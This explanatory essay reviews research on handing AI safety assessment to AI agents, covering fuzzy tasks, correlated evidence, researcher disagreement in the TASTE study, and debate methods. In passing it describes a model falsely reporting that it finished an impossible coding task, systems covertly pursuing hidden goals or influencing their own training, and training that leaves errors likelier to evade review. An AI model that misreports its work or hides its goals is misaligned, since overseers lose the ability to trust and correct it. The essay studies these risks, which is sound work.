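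Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute consider a plan in which AI agents study whether the next, more capable system is safe. The agents and human researchers combine their findings into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new system isn't covertly pursuing a hidden objective. If the assessment is good enough, the developer deploys the system, which then helps assess its successor. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents aren't trying to sabotage the work, but argue that the assessment could still be convincing and badly wrong.

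The reason is that it depends on what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which are "tasks without clear evaluation criteria, for which human judgement is systematically flawed". Recognising a bus in a photograph is fuzzy but easy to supervise, because people are good at it even if they can't define a bus. Bowkis and colleagues name three tasks that are harder:

- **Measuring what you care about.** Researchers can't safely put a powerful system where it could do serious harm and see what happens. They test substitutes, such as its honesty in an evaluation, and have to judge what the results imply about its behaviour elsewhere.
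- **Aggregating correlated evidence.** The findings share assumptions and methods, so several of them may be wrong together.
- **Steering a body of research.** Someone has to decide which questions are worth pursuing and whether the research as a whole has covered enough.

People already make mistakes at these tasks, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-written research to contain errors that are harder to spot. One reason is that developers train models on human approval. Suppose a model makes 100 errors of a kind that reviewers catch 90% of the time and 100 of a kind they catch 10% of the time. Reviewers catch 100 of the 200. If training removes exactly those, 10 errors of the first kind and 90 of the second remain, and reviewers would catch only 18 of them. The model now makes half as many errors, but those that remain are much more likely on average to get past review, even though nobody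 intended to deceive anyone.

Models may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. In one of the paper's examples, an agent names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test to the system being tested. Agents can produce far more research than people can read carefully, and some of their arguments may eventually use concepts that people can't understand.

Errors become correlated in several ways. Agents with the same weights and training data tend to go wrong in the same places, as AI reviewers do. Human reviewers share biases, and a whole field may share a framework. Suppose a new system initially has a 50% chance of being unsafe, and ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if it is safe. If the results are independent, the odds in favour of safety become 2¹⁰ to 1, and the risk falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose that all ten papers rely on the same theory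 of how models behave, and there is still a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers therefore show nothing. The risk is then about

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.051,

or roughly fifty times higher. Ten more papers based on the same theory would hardly lower it.

Bowkis and colleagues point out that some shared assumptions will be unknown, and that the correlations can change suddenly. For example, if a new system learned to influence its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would fail at the same time.

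Science usually recovers from bad judgement because later work exposes it. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through an invisible aether, until experiments and a better theory made them abandon the idea. But a mistaken safety assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous system before anyone could correct the assessment.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could happen, but they don't estimate how likely it is. People caught most of the errors they cite in current models, such as GPT-5.5 falsely reporting in 29% of samples that it had finished an impossible coding task. These errors show that models produce misleading work, but not that reviewers miss it. The argument about shared assumptions seems stronger, because it doesn't depend on any claim about AI and applies to any large body of evidence that few people have read in full.

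### Whether experiments can help with the rest

Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more hopeful. He sorts research by how people evaluate it. For some work, they only have to check whether a number went up. For what he calls normal science, they check whether a hypothesis fits the data or the mathematics is right, and they have a good record of doing so. For conceptual research, such as philosophy and futurism, they mostly have to rely on thinking the arguments through, and their record is much weaker.

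Carlsmith argues that a lot of alignment research is normal science. If AI systems can do that part safely, they can do a great deal of it, including experiments on the methods people use to evaluate research. These experiments could test whether AI assistance helps reviewers catch errors, or how well a model's behaviour on tasks people can check predicts its behaviour on tasks they can't. Better evaluation methods would then help people judge the conceptual work.

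Bowkis and colleagues would answer that experiments also involve fuzzy judgements. An agent searching for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for and how to interpret what it finds. A method that works on the tested cases may also fail on the untested ones, which are the ones that matter.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Carlsmith himself finds it hard to see how AI help could enable an average online worker to evaluate new work in string theory. Bowkis and colleagues propose the kind of experiment he wants, in which non-experts use a review method on questions that experts can already settle. Such an experiment could expose a bad method before people rely on it. If the method did well, someone would still have to judge whether the new questions resemble the ones it was tested on, and Carlsmith's argument doesn't remove the need for that judgment.

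Conceptual arguments may also be somewhat easier to evaluate than the label suggests. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) contains 951 critiques of texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and politics. Experts separately rated how central each critique's target was to the text and how successfully the critique attacked it. A critique that refutes a side remark would score high on strength but low on centrality, much as a premise may be false without the conclusion depending on it. These ratings are still expert opinions, with no answer key to check them against.

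### How far researchers agree about proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a study from Anthropic, measured how consistent such opinions are. Ten AI safety researchers scored 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four of them scored each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. The measure of consistency was how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the researchers in the other pair.

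Before the discussions, they agreed 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Afterwards, they agreed on 49% of all the revised judgements. Agreement was higher only among judgements in which the researcher reported strong confidence, where it was 68%, based on just 65 comparisons.

Baig and colleagues then kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher had scored one at least two points above the other on a five-point scale. They estimate that other researchers would agree with these preferences 77% of the time. The best model they tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the rest did no better than chance. The models gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that prompted it.

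None of these figures measures accuracy, because nobody carried out the research to see which proposals worked, and experts who agree may share a mistake. But if four informed readers can't agree on which of two proposals is better, one reader's verdict is weak evidence, and a model trained to predict that verdict will learn a lot of noise.

### Which of these problems a better breakdown could fix

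Baig and colleagues also recorded the discussions and had a model sort the disagreements by cause. The last column below is a judgement about what would help, and isn't part of their study.

| Cause of disagreement | Share | What might reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | Listing its claims separately |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% | Listing its claims separately |
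| It was unclear how far the proposal answered its question | 5% | Agreeing on the question first |
| One researcher didn't know relevant earlier work | 9% | Looking it up |
| They expected different results, for example from a technique | 23% | Running an experiment |
| They weighed importance, feasibility and novelty differently | 21% | Agreeing on priorities |
| Other | 19% | |

A more careful breakdown could plausibly help with the first three causes, which make up 28% of the disagreements. It could also show two researchers that they disagree only about whether a technique will work on larger models. They would then know which experiment to run, but rereading the argument would not tell them the result.

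Obfuscated arguments are similar. Splitting the 1,000 ranges into 10,000 smaller ones only gives the reviewer more statements that nobody can check. It can help to ask for a different kind of argument, such as one with several independent lines of evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring formal proofs for the mathematical parts of an argument and keeping prover-estimator debate for the less precise parts. Testing the conclusion directly, as the primality test does, is better still when possible.

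Shared assumptions need both approaches. Recording a shared assumption in the dependency graph keeps people from counting ten papers that rely on it as ten independent results, but they can only record assumptions that someone has recognised. Finding the others takes evidence from a different source, such as an experiment that would come out differently if the common theory were false. People also need evidence about the world to tell whether a substitute measures the right thing. A hospital can compare the minutes its triage tool saves with what later happens to patients. For a powerful AI system, developers would have to compare the substitute with how the system behaves when it could do serious harm, and they can't safely run that test.
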